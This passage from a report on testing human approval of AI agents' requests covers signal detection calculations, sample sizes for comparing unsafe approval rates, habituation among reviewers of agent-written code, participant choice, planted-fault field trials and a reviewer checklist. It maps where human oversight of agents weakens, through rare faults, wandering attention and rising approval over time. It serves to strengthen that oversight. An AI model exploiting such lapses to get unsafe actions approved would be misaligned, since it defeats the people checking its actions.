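A calculation shows what a similar shift could do to the Ledger's figures. Signal detection theory, the framework Caruso and colleagues use, measures the ability to tell cases apart as

d′ = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of sound requests refused),

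where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For the Ledger, d′ = z(0.758) − z(0.142) = 0.70 + 1.07 = 1.77. Now suppose d′ stays the same but people refuse only 2% of sound requests. Since z(0.02) = −2.05, the position for unsafe requests is −2.05 + 1.77 = −0.28, which means that people refuse 39% of them and approve 61%. About six of the 10 unsafe requests would get through, which is slightly more than with the bare prompt in the experiment. The 2% is invented, and approving a payment isn't the same as searching an image, but the result shows why a balanced test can't predict performance at work.

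The team should therefore run a second version of the test in which faults are rare, without telling people after each decision whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in studies that gave this feedback, perhaps because people who are repeatedly told they were right that nothing was wrong learn to expect no faults.

A clearer layout may not solve the problem if people have stopped paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people's searches for rare and common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). A second approver may also help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same low rate of positives can develop the same bias, so their errors don't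 cancel out.

### How many people a test needs

The unsafe approval rates for the log (32.5%) and the Ledger (24.2%) each come from 120 decisions, too few to tell whether the arrangement made a difference.

*Randomized community trial on nosocomial infection control educational module for nurses*, a trial protocol from Yemen, uses the standard formula for comparing two proportions. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions per group is

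n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.325 and p₂ = 0.242, the steps are:

1. The average rate, p̄, is 0.2835.
2. The first term is 1.96 × √0.4063 = 1.249.
3. The second term is 0.84 × √0.4028 = 0.533.
4. Their sum, squared, is 1.782² ≈ 3.18.
5. The squared difference between the rates is 0.083² ≈ 0.0069.
6. Dividing 3.18 by 0.0069 gives about 460.

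Each group therefore needs about 460 unsafe decisions. By the same formula, a test with 120 independent decisions per group would detect a true difference of this size only about 30% of the time.

The decisions weren't independent, because each person made six unsafe ones and someone who is careless in one decision tends to be careless in others. The protocol corrects for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are. The protocol assumed a ρ of 0.05 for nurses in the same hospital, while *The Saskatchewan rural health study* assumed 0.3 or 0.5 for members of the same household.

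| ρ | Multiplier for six decisions each | Unsafe decisions per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 460 | 77 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 575 | 96 |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 1,150 | 192 |

The approval experiment had 20 people per group. A pilot can estimate ρ for the actual task. The analysis also has to allow for differences between cases, as Hossain and colleagues' did, because having 200 people judge the same six faults tests only those six faults.

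### Habituation

A 20-minute session can't show what happens after months of use. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in public software projects. The overall approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on the agents' code in the later half.

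Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, so the agents may have improved instead. A team can avoid this problem by planting equally difficult faults across several weeks. If people approve more of these faults towards the end, better agents can't be the reason.

People can also improve with practice. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. A single average would not show a change in either direction, so the team should report early and late results separately.

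### Who should take part

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople, often for tasks outside their experience. A display for auditors should be tested on auditors, and one for Maria should be tested on people who approve payments but don't read logs for a living. Participants with relevant skills can do better. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

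Experts need testing too. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how rare targets affected them. People who check one thing carefully may also neglect another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some kinds of action without close review.

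Studies that recruit participants online need to screen the responses. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, submissions that failed attention checks, implausibly fast answers and five responses self-identified as coming from bots or language models.

The test should also include people who use screen readers, magnification or only a keyboard. Most participants in the first Microsoft study who stated a preference liked visual elements, but one pointed out that text could suit screen readers. A delegation graph needs a text version that states who gave authority to whom, and a warning needs words as well as colour. Reading order also matters, because a blind director gets a worse display than a sighted one if a screen reader reaches the "Approve" button before the line about the changed account number. The team should compare error rates for these users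 as well as asking whether they could finish, and check that approvals don't lapse before they finish reading.

### Trials at work

A field trial has to plant unsafe requests, because waiting for real ones would take too long. If 1% of requests are unsafe, collecting 460 decisions on unsafe requests would take 46,000 requests for each display.

Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts a fictitious weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and notifies the screener that it was fake once they spot it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, with 102 students searching for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary images helped students find more of the real targets without noticeably more false alarms.

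Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that planted targets had to resemble the real ones. Planting only expired grants might therefore do little to help people notice a wrong principal. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found that planted cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Planted faults can also make people more alert, in which case the trial will overstate how well they do once it ends. A company can limit this distortion by planting few faults and having someone thoroughly check a random sample of ordinary approvals. It should tell staff that the trial includes planted requests, without saying which ones, and make sure that approving a planted request can't move money or send data.

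### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can use this list to decide whether a test supports using a display. The display fails if any answer is no.

1. Did the team write the answers from the records before testing began?
2. Did the test include all five faults, with a sound twin for each?
3. Did the team set a maximum unsafe approval rate and a minimum legitimate approval rate in advance, and did the display meet both, allowing for the margin of error?
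4. Did it meet the unsafe limit for each kind of fault, and not just on average?
5. Could people distinguish "not authorised" from "can't tell"?
6. Were people less confident when they were wrong than when they were right?
7. Did the sample size allow for several decisions by each person?
8. Did the intended users take part, including people who use screen readers?
9. Did the display still meet both limits when faults were rare and after weeks of use?
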